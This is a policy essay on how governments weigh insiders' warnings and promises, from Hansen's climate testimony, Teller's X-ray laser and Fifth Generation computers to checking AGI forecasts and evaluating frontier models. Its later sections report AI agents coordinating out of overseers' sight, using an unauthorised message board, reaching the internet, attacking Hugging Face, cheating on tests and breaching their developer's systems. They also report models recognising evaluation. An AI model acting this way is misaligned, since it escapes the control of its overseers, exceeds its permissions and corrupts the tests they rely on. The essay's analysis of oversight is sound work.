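Senator Timothy Wirth, a Colorado Democrat, helped arrange another hearing for 23 June 1988. He later said that his staff had asked the weather service which day was usually the hottest in Washington. The country was in a severe drought, and the temperature in the city reached about 98°F that day. Wirth also used to say that they had opened the windows of the hearing room the night before so that the air conditioning couldn't cope. He withdrew that story in 2015, saying he had learned that it didn't happen. The hearing still shows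 how an advocate can choose a moment when people are ready to listen, without changing the evidence.

Hansen told the committee that the Earth was warmer than at any time since measurements began. He said he was 99% confident that the recent warming was not a chance fluctuation. He attributed it to the greenhouse effect with "a high degree of confidence", but gave no percentage for that. The next day the *New York Times* reported on its front page that he was 99% certain that carbon dioxide and other artificial gases had caused the warming. The article overstated his certainty, as some reports of Coxon's and Amodei's warnings did theirs.

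Many climate scientists thought Hansen had gone too far even without that change. They mostly agreed that greenhouse gases would warm the planet, but not that anyone had yet detected the effect. Hansen worked for the government, and in 1989 the White House budget office rewrote parts of his testimony to make his conclusions sound less certain. He told senators that it had done so.

His main conclusion has held up well. The middle scenario in his 1988 projections showed about 50% more warming than occurred. A 2020 study by Zeke Hausfather and colleagues found that this was mostly because emissions of some greenhouse gases grew less than he assumed, and that his model related gases to temperature fairly accurately.

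### Thirty-four years without a major law

The hearing quickly changed what politicians said. That August, George H. W. Bush, then running for president, promised to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change by the end of the year.

Congress was much slower to pass laws. Wirth's 1988 energy bill failed. In 1992 the Senate approved a climate treaty that set no binding limits on emissions. The House passed an energy tax in 1993, but it failed in the Senate. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that bound rich countries but exempted developing ones. The House passed limits on emissions in 2009, but the Senate never voted on them. Congress did not pass a major climate law until August 2022, and that law relied on roughly $370 billion in subsidies rather than a tax or a limit on emissions.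 In 2025 Congress repealed many of those subsidies.

Regulators acted before Congress did, but still more than twenty years after Hansen's testimony. The Environmental Protection Agency began to limit greenhouse gases from cars in 2010, using a law from 1970.

### Messengers, remedies and laws

| | Fission | Recombinant DNA | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What insiders knew | A chain reaction in uranium was probably possible | The new experiments were possible, but their hazards were unknown | Temperatures were rising, and models explained why |
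| How certain they were | Almost certain of a chain reaction, much less of a bomb | Openly uncertain | 99% confident of a real warming trend |
| Who carried the message | Sachs, then Oliphant and Bush | Berg and other biologists | Hansen and Wirth |
| What remedy was ready | A go-between and some funding, then a plan for a bomb | A pause, then containment | Nothing that Congress would accept |
| Time to act | 6 months to the first money, about 30 to full approval | Pause at once, guidelines in 23 months | 34 years to a major law |
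| Whether the warning was right | Yes about the bomb, no about Germany | The feared harm never appeared | Yes |

Famous or well-connected messengers could get a hearing, but seldom much more. Einstein's name and Sachs's friendship with Roosevelt led to a committee and $6,000. Few Americans had heard of Oliphant, but he helped bring about a full programme because he brought a technical case that other physicists could check. The MAUD report's errors did little to reduce its influence and may even have increased it, since Roosevelt might have hesitated over a plant expected to cost 40 times as much.

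Climate policy seems to have stalled because many people had to agree to it and most of them would have paid for it. Hansen brought no remedy, but that is a weaker explanation, because economists had been proposing carbon taxes since the 1970s. Roosevelt could approve the bomb in secret, and a few hundred biologists could pause their own work, but a carbon tax needed a majority in both houses of Congress and would have raised prices for almost everyone. This supports the idea that mild proposals survive, and it suggests that having a proposal ready matters less when powerful groups would lose by it.

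None of the warnings led to a federal statute within three years. Officials used powers and money they already had for the bomb programme and the NIH guidelines, and an old law for the early limits on car emissions. Counting only new statutes would miss the two quickest responses. But rules that an agency makes alone are easier to undo; the NIH, for example, relaxed its guidelines without asking Congress.

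## Earlier promises from insiders: missile defence, Fifth Generation computers and nanotechnology

People who warn that AGI is near often also promise that it will cure diseases and make its owners rich. Governments have acted on insiders' promises before, including promises of an X-ray laser that could shoot down missiles, computers that could reason and machines that could build things atom by atom. None arrived on schedule, but each promise affected where public money went.

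The sociology of expectations studies how statements about the future change research in the present. *Promising technology* (Van Lente, 1993), one of the field's founding works, centrally claims that promises turn into requirements. This can become a cycle. A researcher who wants support promises that a technology will do something valuable. If funders believe the promise, they pay for the work, and the researcher then has to meet it. Other laboratories and countries see the funding and feel they must take part. Soon so many people are working on the technology that their activity looks like evidence that it is coming, which makes the next promise easier to believe.

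*The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006, quoted in Nerlich, 2017) calls expectations "performative", meaning that they help to bring about what they describe. The usual example is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chipmaker Fairchild, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade. He later revised this to every two years, and chip companies planned their products around the forecast because each expected its rivals to keep up.

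The cycle explains why a promise can survive for years without results, but it doesn't show that the promise is false. True and false promises both attract money, and money can't make a physically impossible device work.

### Teller's letters and Woodruff's corrections

An X-ray laser weapon would use a nuclear bomb to make thin rods of material emit beams of X-rays in the instant before the blast destroyed them. In the early 1980s, scientists at Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, showed in underground tests that a bomb could power such a laser, but they didn't know whether the beam could ever be bright enough to destroy a missile in flight.

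Edward Teller, who had led the development of the hydrogen bomb and helped to found Livermore, thought the main scientific question was settled. On 22 December 1983 he wrote to George Keyworth, President Reagan's science adviser, that three measurements from a test were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the laser was ready for engineering. Nine months earlier Reagan had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, to research defences against nuclear missiles.

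Roy Woodruff, the Livermore manager responsible for the laser, drafted a correction within a week, according to GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), a review by Congress's investigative office. He wanted to change Teller's phrase to "solid qualitative agreement", a looser match, and to say that the laser wasn't ready for engineering. Livermore's director, Roger Batzel, preferred that Woodruff not send the letter, and he didn't. Batzel thought that Keyworth, a physicist himself, knew Teller was a "technical optimist" and would allow for it.

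A year later Teller wrote to Paul Nitze, the chief arms control negotiator, about a much brighter design called Super-Excalibur. He said one laser "the size of an executive desk" could potentially shoot down every land-based Soviet missile. The design was mostly theory, and Livermore had not yet tried it in a nuclear test. But in a letter to Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, Teller wrote that success would take "considerable luck".

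Woodruff drafted a letter to Nitze that called such a weapon "Not impossible, but very unlikely". Batzel again preferred that he not send it, partly because it discussed money, which was supposed to go through the Energy Department. Instead, Woodruff briefed Nitze for about two hours but left nothing in writing. He never got to put his view to McFarlane, and he resigned from his post in October 1985.

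### Four reviews of one laser

The dispute became public two years later, when a group of scientists who mostly opposed SDI released a letter of complaint by Woodruff. Woodruff told reporters they would never learn which of Teller's statements he objected to, because the information was "legitimately classified" (Los Angeles Times' *Teller Gave Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says* (1987)).

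GAO published some of the statements the following June, but its review only partly supported Woodruff. In a January 1984 memo, he had described two of the three measurements as "in excellent quantitative agreement with predictions". Livermore's official presentations had also given dates close to Teller's for the first, less ambitious design. Those dates slipped by a few years between June 1982 and February 1983, and they assumed a level of funding that never came. A forecast that depends on funding is hard to prove wrong, because the forecaster can attribute a missed date to a lack of money.

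GAO judged Teller's statements by whether they matched Livermore's official ones, and didn't check whether either were true. Both sets of statements came from the same laboratory, so they could easily share a mistake, and at least once they did. In April 1985, Teller's colleague Lowell Wood gave the CIA director energy figures that Livermore also believed at the time, but the laboratory found errors in its measurements and revised them that summer. GAO's *SDI Program* (1986) reports that Livermore gave SDI officials the corrected results in July, a month after presenting the originals.

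The Energy Department had asked two physicists to investigate in 1987. One of them, John Foster, who had directed Livermore in the 1960s, reported that the officials who had heard the optimistic claims did not feel misled. People can be misled without realising it, but a memo from June 1985 supports Foster's finding in Keyworth's case. Before Teller visited the White House, Keyworth warned the chief of staff about "rather startling claims" for the laser and called its feasibility uncertain (Keyworth, 1985, *Dr. Edward Teller's Visit With the President*). Reagan was less well placed to judge. He saw Teller for about 15 minutes on the afternoon of the visit, and his diary records only that Congress was cutting money for missile defence research.

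The most independent check came from an American Physical Society study group made up of Bloembergen, Patel, Avizonis and 14 others. In *Science and Technology of Directed Energy Weapons*, published in 1987, the group reported that the X-ray laser existed but that nobody had proved it could be militarily useful. The group thought that, even in the best circumstances, deciding whether any beam weapon could work as a missile defence would take a decade or more of intensive research. These findings are hard to reconcile with "ready for engineering", and they came more than three years after Teller's first letter.

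Even after GAO's 1988 report, the energy secretary, John Herrington, discouraged open argument. He said "I put my money on Dr. Teller" and told scientists to fight out their disagreements inside the laboratory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*.

### What the laser did for Star Wars

Teller's disputed letters can't have persuaded Reagan to start SDI, because Teller wrote them afterwards. But Teller had met Reagan in September 1982, six months before the announcement, and the journalist Robert Scheer thought this meeting was decisive. In *The Whistle Blower*, a letter to the *Los Angeles Times*, a retired colonel named Hall objected that missile defence had never depended on the X-ray laser. Scheer replied that the evidence showed the laser was the basis of Reagan's hope for a breakthrough.

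Time's *How Reagan Became a Believer* gives a more complicated account. William Clark, then national security adviser, attended Teller's meeting and weakened his case with sceptical questions. McFarlane, Clark's deputy, took up missile defence weeks later for other reasons, including the stalled arms talks and a growing movement in Congress to freeze nuclear weapons. He found an ally in Admiral James Watkins, and in February 1983 the military chiefs told Reagan that defensive technology deserved a major research effort. The historian Westwick (2008), in *Remembering Reagan and SDI*, adds that Reagan had apparently heard about new ideas for missile defence from several sources by 1980. Teller probably strengthened a belief that Reagan already held, while McFarlane coupled missile defence to the problems of the stalled talks and the freeze movement.

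The laser also took only a small part of the money. Kirkus Reviews, summarising a 1992 book by the journalist William Broad, says that Teller's enthusiasm won over Reagan and other officials "to the tune of $25 billion", but that is roughly what all of SDI had cost by then. In the 1986 fiscal year, SDI had nearly $3 billion and gave Livermore $20 million of it for the X-ray laser. The Pentagon proposed to transfer another $62 million to the three weapons laboratories. The Energy Department also spent a secret amount on the laser, so the full cost was higher. Keyworth wrote that the administration had deliberately kept the laser "out of SDI's limelight", because it was nuclear and would work well as a first-strike weapon.

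The promise did create requirements for other people. In December 1983, Physics Today described a report that urged engineers to quickly develop a tracking and pointing system for the laser, years before anyone could know whether the laser would work as a weapon. The Energy Department told Congress that the only way to judge what Soviet scientists might achieve was to do the same research. By that argument, the programme could continue even if its own results were poor.

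According to *X-ray lasers*, a history by the Livermore physicist Nilsen, Soviet scientists started a programme to find out whether a laser like the one in a 1981 American magazine article was possible, and they produced X-ray lasers in nuclear tests in 1987. Keyworth, meanwhile, had cited Soviet work as a reason for the United States to continue its own. The American programme became Livermore's largest research effort and ended when the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992. It produced no weapon, but it did lead to better X-ray optics, very light materials called aerogels and new methods of mammography.

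### Japan's Fifth Generation and the answers to it

In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers, which would run on many processors at once and use formal logic to draw conclusions from stored knowledge. According to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993), the project cost ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) and employed around 100 young engineers.

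The project became famous in America through *The Fifth Generation* (1983), by the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck. They predicted that within ten years Japan would have machines that could reason intelligently and would change work as much as the Industrial Revolution had. They argued that the country that introduced these machines would become the leading economic and strategic power, so the United States had to respond more vigorously (The Christian Science Monitor's *The great race*). Feigenbaum knew the field as well as anyone, but he had also co-founded companies that would benefit if the government followed his advice. They sold expert systems, which are programs that apply a specialist's rules to a problem.

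The US military's research agency, DARPA, started its Strategic Computing Initiative the same year. In *Strategic Computing* (2002), the historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman report that its managers had their own reasons for wanting the programme, but that DARPA's director found the Japanese threat useful in selling it to Congress. As with the London congestion charge, advocates had a solution first and then looked for a problem to justify it.

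Britain responded with the Alvey Programme. A government inquiry had recommended spending £350 million over five years, and ministers announced their support in April 1983. The inquiry had proposed that the government pay 90% of the cost of some industrial projects, but ministers offered 50% for all of them because they thought companies should show some commitment (Hansard (1983)). Elektor's *Computers of tomorrow* (1986) put the state's share at £200 million and industry's at £150 million. By July 1985 the programme had allocated £133 million to 192 projects (Hansard (1985)).

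| Programme | Budget | Stated goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | About $417 million over ten years | Computers that reason from stored knowledge | Working parallel machines and logic software, little commercial use |
| Strategic Computing (US) | About $1 billion, 1983 to 1993 | Machine intelligence, shown in a self-driving army vehicle, a pilot's assistant and a system for managing naval battles | Advances in parallel computing, but no general machine intelligence |
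| Alvey (Britain) | £350 million over five years | Competitive British chips, software and "knowledge-based systems" | Mixed |

At 1983 exchange rates, £350 million was about $530 million, so the American and British programmes each cost more than the Japanese one that had prompted them. The comparison is rough, since Alvey covered much more than AI and Japanese companies did related work of their own. Still, a legislator who had compared the budgets might have questioned whether 100 engineers could take over the world economy.

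Critics called the Fifth Generation project a failure because it had no commercial results. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, reply that its main purpose was basic research for the benefit of the international community, and that it never aimed to make Japanese industry more competitive. The point about basic research is fair, and the project did publish its work. But its early plans also described systems suited to the main computer applications of the 1990s, and very few people used the project's machines for such applications.

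The computer scientist Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, credited the project with showing that logic could serve as a single framework for designing both machines and software, and with large gains from running processors in parallel. But Bibel, who acknowledged his own dealings with the project's researchers, thought its main effect was political and social. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, similarly found that abroad it mainly affected how governments organised research. European companies and universities had previously had very little contact, even within one country. Better cooperation may have been worth the money, but it isn't what the people warning about Japan had promised. Georghiou (2018), in *To every thing there is a season*, recalls that the evaluation he helped to write of Britain's Alvey programme found mixed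 results.

The warnings about Japan's Fifth Generation computer project are the closest precedent for using a foreign AI race to win public money, as advocates now do with China. Japan was a real rival and had announced its plans openly, but the people who issued the warnings overestimated how far and how fast it would progress. They also backed the wrong method, since they favoured systems built on rules written by people, whereas most progress in AI since then has come from systems that learn from data.

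But computers in 2026 can reason, translate and write programs, and their effects on work may yet rival those of the Industrial Revolution. Feigenbaum and McCorduck were wrong about the decade and the country, but much less wrong about where computing was going. It would have been a worse mistake to conclude from the project's failure that such machines would never exist. Still, an official setting a five-year budget in 1983 needed the decade to be right most of all.

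### How Drexler lost control of nanotechnology

Eric Drexler did more than anyone to make nanotechnology famous. In *Engines of Creation* (1986) he described "assemblers", tiny machines that would put molecules together in any stable arrangement and so could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. He called this molecular manufacturing and warned that self-copying machines might get out of control.

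In June 1992 Drexler testified to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Al Gore, who was interested in cleaner manufacturing. Drexler said that major applications within about 15 years would not surprise him. By 2007 nobody had built an assembler. Drexler was less of an insider than Teller because he had no large laboratory, although he had a doctorate in the subject and had written a technical book on it.

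President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000, and it spent about $464 million in its first full year. The government had drawn on some of the appeal of Drexler's ideas. It called a 1999 public brochure *Nanotechnology: Shaping the World Atom by Atom*, and Clinton talked about materials ten times as strong as steel and about detecting tumours only a few cells in size. But he credited the physicist Richard Feynman with the idea and didn't mention Drexler. The programme also defined nanotechnology by size, roughly as work on structures between 1 and 100 nanometres across. Thousands of chemists and materials scientists already did such work, and they could now apply for the money without believing that assemblers were possible.

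Three months after Clinton's speech, Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, took up Drexler's warning in a widely read article in *Wired*. This gave the programme's supporters a strong reason to reject assemblers, because a public that feared tiny self-copying robots might turn against the whole field. They also had scientific objections. Richard Smalley, a Nobel prize-winning chemist who had urged Congress to fund the initiative, argued that an assembler would need more "fingers" than could fit around a reaction, and that atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and pointed out that ribosomes, the molecular machines in every living cell, build proteins by holding reactive molecules in place. Smalley answered that this kind of chemistry needs water and can't make materials such as steel or silicon crystals. In their last exchange, in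 December 2003, he also accused Drexler of frightening children.

In November 2003 Congress passed a law authorising $3.7 billion for nanotechnology over four years. An earlier version had called for a study of whether molecular manufacturing was possible. The final version called for a study of "molecular self-assembly" instead, which chemists already did. The National Research Council looked at Drexler's proposal anyway, and reported in 2006 that nobody could yet reliably predict what such systems would be able to do. It recommended experiments to find out. By then the government had spent several years and well over a billion dollars on nanotechnology without an independent opinion on the idea that had made the subject exciting.

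Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, treats nanotechnology and AI as similar cases, in which promises spread through the media on a huge scale as stories about the future. Drexler's case suggests that an author can lose much of the control over what a story means as it spreads. Officials adopted the word "nanotechnology" and the excitement around it, while specialists who wanted research grants decided what counted as nanotechnology. Something similar may be happening to "superintelligence", now that federal agencies must call all AI "super intelligence".

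### Who checked, and a promise that came true

| Promise | Who checked it | What they could check |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray laser ready for engineering | The Energy Department and the American Physical Society in 1987, then GAO in 1988 | Mostly documents and interviews; the society's group also reviewed the physics |
| Reasoning computers from Japan within ten years | Computer scientists from Japan and abroad | Working machines and published papers, near the end of the project |
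| Major uses of molecular manufacturing in about 15 years | Smalley in public debate, then the National Research Council | Theory and a few related experiments |

Secrecy made the laser the hardest of these to judge from outside, and the Fifth Generation was the easiest because its researchers published so much. Even so, nobody could evaluate its machines before they were built. The physicists had an advantage because they could calculate the gap between a laser's measured power and the power a weapon would need.

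These cases can't show how often insiders' promises fail, because people remember and study them largely for their disappointments. An estimate would need a list of promises drawn up before anyone knew the results. Some of those promises would have come true, including the one behind the Human Genome Project. In 1988 a committee of scientists told the US government that mapping and sequencing human DNA would take about 15 years and cost $200 million a year, or $3 billion in all. The project began in 1990 and was declared complete in April 2003, two years early and at a cost of about $2.7 billion.

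Competition from a private company helped the scientists sequencing the human genome, who did not finish the hardest 8% until 2022. But they had promised something others could measure, with a price, a date and a standard for errors, and anyone could download the sequence and check it. Advocates' promise that the genome would transform medicine had no such standard, and researchers were still arguing over whether it had come true long after the sequencing was done.

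## How governments can check what insiders tell them

In October 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described a friend at Anthropic who expected AI to beat people at AI research within nine months and cited "information on the inside". Hashim and Irwin report that Patel thought anyone who really believed this should publish the evidence. A senator who heard the same claim from a constituent at Anthropic would also have no evidence to examine, and would probably know less than Patel about what to ask for.

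### What officials can judge for themselves

A member of the US House may employ up to 18 permanent staff, and the aide who handles technology usually handles several other subjects. In 2017 the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that studies how Congress works, surveyed senior congressional staff. Only 6% were very satisfied that members had enough time and resources to understand and deliberate on policy. Congress closed its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

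Members also have other worries about AI. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, describes an April 2026 roundtable where one member was alarmed that federal workers might be putting sensitive data into chatbots. Another asked whether the law should ban AI pornography that uses a real person's likeness. A third feared that a model might refuse, on moral grounds, to let American forces use lethal force. Working on these reasonable concerns wouldn't teach anyone to judge a forecast of AGI.

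Officials who can't assess an argument often assess the person making it. The senior House Democrat who spoke to Solender, for example, trusted people less if they made extreme predictions. This saves time, and most extreme predictions do fail. But it also penalises candour, because an insider who sincerely expects a catastrophe must understate it or be ignored. The same Democrat wanted to leave the subject to a select committee, which was more sensible because a few members and their staff could learn enough to question insiders properly.

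Other officials consider insiders' motives. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) found Republicans dismissing the warnings as a money grab, although they seemed to trust the technology.

By late October, lawmakers and White House officials were also complaining that AI executives swung between promising prosperity and predicting an apocalypse, according to Kommersant's *Axios* (2026), a Russian summary of an Axios report. Those predictions are compatible, since a powerful technology could bring either outcome. The officials had a stronger complaint about Anthropic, which they said had withheld information about incidents in which its models affected government websites. If a company is slow to tell the government what its models have done, officials have reason to doubt what it tells them about future models.

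### Testing models

An independent test can show whether a model can complete particular tasks under stated conditions, and a series of tests can show how quickly models are improving. To predict a date for AGI from these results, a forecaster has to assume that the trend will continue and that the tasks represent most intellectual work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), a report on a forum held at the US Capitol in September 2025, says participants found existing benchmarks poorly suited to policy. The participants wanted to know whether AI could automate research or work alone for long periods.

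A test can understate a model's abilities, because a model that fails might succeed with better instructions or more computing power. A failure is therefore weak evidence that an ability is years away. A test can also overstate a model's abilities if the model cheats. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that most of the agents involved had obtained the correct test answer "via cheating".

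Kokotajlo warned senators that models increasingly recognise when someone is evaluating them, so their behaviour in tests will soon reveal almost nothing about how they behave elsewhere. This is a bigger problem for judging a model's safety than its capability because, although a model might hide an ability, it can't easily fake a mathematical proof that a computer has checked.

Most outside testers see a model only around the time of its release, while insiders may base their forecasts on models still months from release. Governments need access to the companies to check those forecasts.

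### Evaluators inside the companies

In spring 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and some non-public information. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people knowing. The companies decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control over its report. Two months later, OpenAI's agents coordinated for days before the company understood what they were doing. This was not quite a rogue deployment, but it makes METR's conclusion look reasonable.

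METR had less freedom when it investigated that incident. OpenAI let it examine only one of several incidents and gave it only six days on the premises, as Kokotajlo complained to senators. He compared this to inviting an investigator to Jurassic Park after a worker's death but forbidding questions about the other escaped dinosaurs.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) confirms these limits but makes OpenAI sound more cooperative. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research were originally due to spend two days at OpenAI at the end of July. When they raised problems with the data, OpenAI invited them back twice in August. It first gave them about 285 transcripts of the agents' work, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later added a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. They also spoke to nine OpenAI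 researchers.

OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded the earlier incidents in training and the agents' later breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure. METR also could not investigate how training had produced the behaviour, though it had called for independent investigations of root causes, according to The Decoder. Outsiders therefore have to rely on OpenAI's explanation of how the behaviour arose.

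OpenAI called the investigation independent. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR said the company had removed nothing important beyond what the text noted. The two organisations' accounts of the attack differ, which suggests that METR did not simply repeat what OpenAI told it. OpenAI says a primary cause was agents looking for answers online, while METR thought the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test would be scored.

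When access is voluntary, evaluators have reason to worry about being invited back. METR needs good relations with AI companies, and didn't want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. In a footnote to its report, it says these concerns affected its judgement calls about drafting and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. A legal right of access would give evaluators less reason to worry.

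Evaluators also need time and staff. METR's small team couldn't read over a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so it had AI agents do much of the analysis. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that their analysis was deliberately misleading.

An investigation like this can check claims that companies are losing control of their agents, but it can't show when AGI will arrive. For that, evaluators would need to see the companies' research records and the models still in development.

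Some legislators want to make outside checks more routine. According to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), California's legislature has passed a bill, SB 813, that would require the state, by January 2028, to certify independent organisations to test frontier models. An article in Fortune (2026) argued for independent verification under a proposed federal law, the FRONTIER Act, on the grounds that most experts on frontier AI safety work for the companies building it. Certification could help change that, but if Amodei's forecast is right, powerful AI might arrive six months before California's deadline.

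### Incident reports and research records

State laws now require developers to report some serious incidents. These reports can show officials what AI agents do outside a planned test, but the number of incidents is a poor guide to how close AGI is. That number could rise because models are more capable, because companies run more of them, or because someone is looking harder for incidents.

Companies also can't report what they haven't understood. In late May, one OpenAI team saw agents using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who responded to a security incident on 5 July did not know about the board, and the company did not link its agents to the Hugging Face attack until 20 July. If the reporting deadline ran from when a company identifies an incident, officials might have heard nothing until two months after the first signs. State attorneys general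 can demand more information later. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Measures of how far AI has automated research come closest to testing what insiders say about timelines. METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 about how they use AI, but people's impressions of their own productivity can be far from what researchers measure. Company records would be better because they could show, for example, how many experiments AI agents design without help, or how much less computing power a new training method needs to reach the same result. Governments can use such records to establish how fast research is going now, but not that it will keep accelerating, because the last tasks left to people may be the hardest to automate.

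A committee could use these records to test a private forecast. Patel's friend expected AI to surpass human researchers by about July 2027. Members could ask Anthropic, in confidence, what its measurements should show by January if the forecast is right, and then compare them when January comes. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, made his own forecast easier to assess by citing evidence that outsiders can examine. He said AI was now more likely to become able to fully improve itself in 2027 than in 2028, and pointed to progress in mathematics and a benchmark of research ability.

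### Scoring forecasters

Officials can also ask a panel of forecasters for probabilities and score them against what happens. A common method is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and 0.9² = 0.81 if it doesn't.

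Scoring forecasts by their squared error, where lower scores are better, discourages exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster privately believes that an event has a 60% chance. If they say 60%, their expected score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. If they say 90% to sound more impressive, their expected score rises to 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. If an executive says only that AGI is "close", the claim can't be scored because it gives no probability or date.

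A forecaster who scores well on benchmarks may still be wrong about AGI. But officials can ask panels of forecasters questions that will be settled before they have to decide, such as whether METR will find that AI has sped up research at a company by a stated amount. British intelligence officials set up an internal forecasting platform in 2020, so governments don't have to rely on outsiders for this.

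### Public institutes and the Super Intelligence Force

The British AI Security Institute and the US centre formerly called CAISI can test models for ministers and answer their follow-up questions. They can also handle classified information that a private evaluator might never see. In December 2025 the British institute reported that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling about every eight months. Officials can compare this trend with METR's, though it covers only hacking.

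Both institutes still depend on companies agreeing to share unreleased models, and on their governments, which can change their priorities or discourage inconvenient findings. But a government without such expertise is worse off. Negele and colleagues concluded that Europe had limited "strategic awareness", meaning the ability to monitor progress at the frontier, and recommended that the president of the European Commission order a report on preparing for AGI.

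On 4 October 2026, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" in AI (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). It has four leaders, including its chair, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Another is Scott Kupor, a former managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders fund Leading the Future.

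The White House's AI task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), it asked the president's science advisers to report on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". The last should include AI agents that escape their developers' control. The task force did not list how soon AI will automate its own research as a subject, although the answer affects how urgent the other three are.

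*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system through which companies give the government early warning of hacks, breaches and other incidents. The Super Intelligence Force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but participants in the first meeting discussed no new laws or rules. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force has no statutory authority.

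The administration can also pressure companies in other ways, as it did with the June export controls. In an August letter published by Sen. Warner's office (2026), senators had already complained about the process and transparency of the administration's actions on access to AI models. The task force may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). The government would then again rely on the companies to report on themselves.

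### Whether policy should depend on timelines

Better checks would reduce uncertainty about timelines but not remove it, and people disagree about how much weight officials should give any forecast. Salvaggio argued in 2025 that policymakers were acting on a minority view. He cited the researchers' doubts about scaling and the 77% of them who would prioritize designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over directly pursuing AGI. But the 77% figure reflects what researchers want rather than what they expect, and a minority view can still deserve attention if being unprepared would do great harm.

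Salvaggio warns, more persuasively, that governments may put off hard decisions in the hope that AGI will make them easier. For instance, they may let AI use more energy now because it might solve climate change later. If AGI takes decades, they will have lost that time.

In *Powerless Predictions*, an essay from spring 2025, Leicht argues that AI policy groups have made accurate forecasts but wasted that advantage. He thinks policy windows in AI close too fast for anyone to start preparing after they open. He wants each organisation to bet on one narrow prediction. A group that expects job losses to come first, for example, should work with unions and develop policies for displaced workers. Some groups would bet wrongly and become almost irrelevant, but he hopes that together the groups would cover the main possibilities.

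This is better advice for campaigners than for governments. If one advocacy group makes the wrong bet, another may be ready, but a country has only one government to respond. Leicht's examples of past failures also have little to do with when AGI will arrive. He says safety advocates failed to foresee political polarisation and the growing economic pressure to build AI. They would have needed better political forecasts to avoid those mistakes.

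The Federation of American Scientists report recommends "no-regrets" measures, which would be useful whether AGI comes soon or late. They include government testing, emergency plans and a way for companies to share information about incidents. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, funded the report and helped to organise the forum. Participants agreed that uncertainty strengthens the case for planning early. That is true of cheap plans, but uncertainty can also be a reason to delay measures that are expensive or hard to reverse.

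### Two measures under short and long timelines

Suppose a government is considering two measures for the next five years. The numbers, in billions of dollars, are invented.

| Measure | Cost | Benefit if AGI arrives within five years | Benefit if it takes twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government team with access to unreleased models | 0.5 | 20 | 2 |
| A strict limit on computing power for AI research | 40 | 100 | 5 |

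The testing team is worth its cost under both timelines, because even if AGI is twenty years off, the team would find security flaws and other problems in the systems companies build in the meantime. The limit on computing power gains $60 billion under the short timeline but loses $35 billion under the long one, because it would delay useful research long before the dangerous systems were near.

If *p* is the chance that AGI arrives within five years, the limit breaks even when 100*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 40, or when *p* is about 37%. The official therefore needs a good idea of whether the chance is above or below that figure, not an exact date. The estimated benefits matter just as much, since doubling the good the limit would do under the short timeline would lower the break-even chance to about 18%.

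The government could also prepare the limit without imposing it, by passing the necessary law and working out how to verify compliance. It could then impose the limit if AI passed an agreed signpost, such as carrying out most of a company's research without human help. This would cost far less than imposing a limit today, but the companies would hold the data showing whether AI had reached the signpost. They would have a strong reason to report that it hadn't, so the government would need the testing team first.
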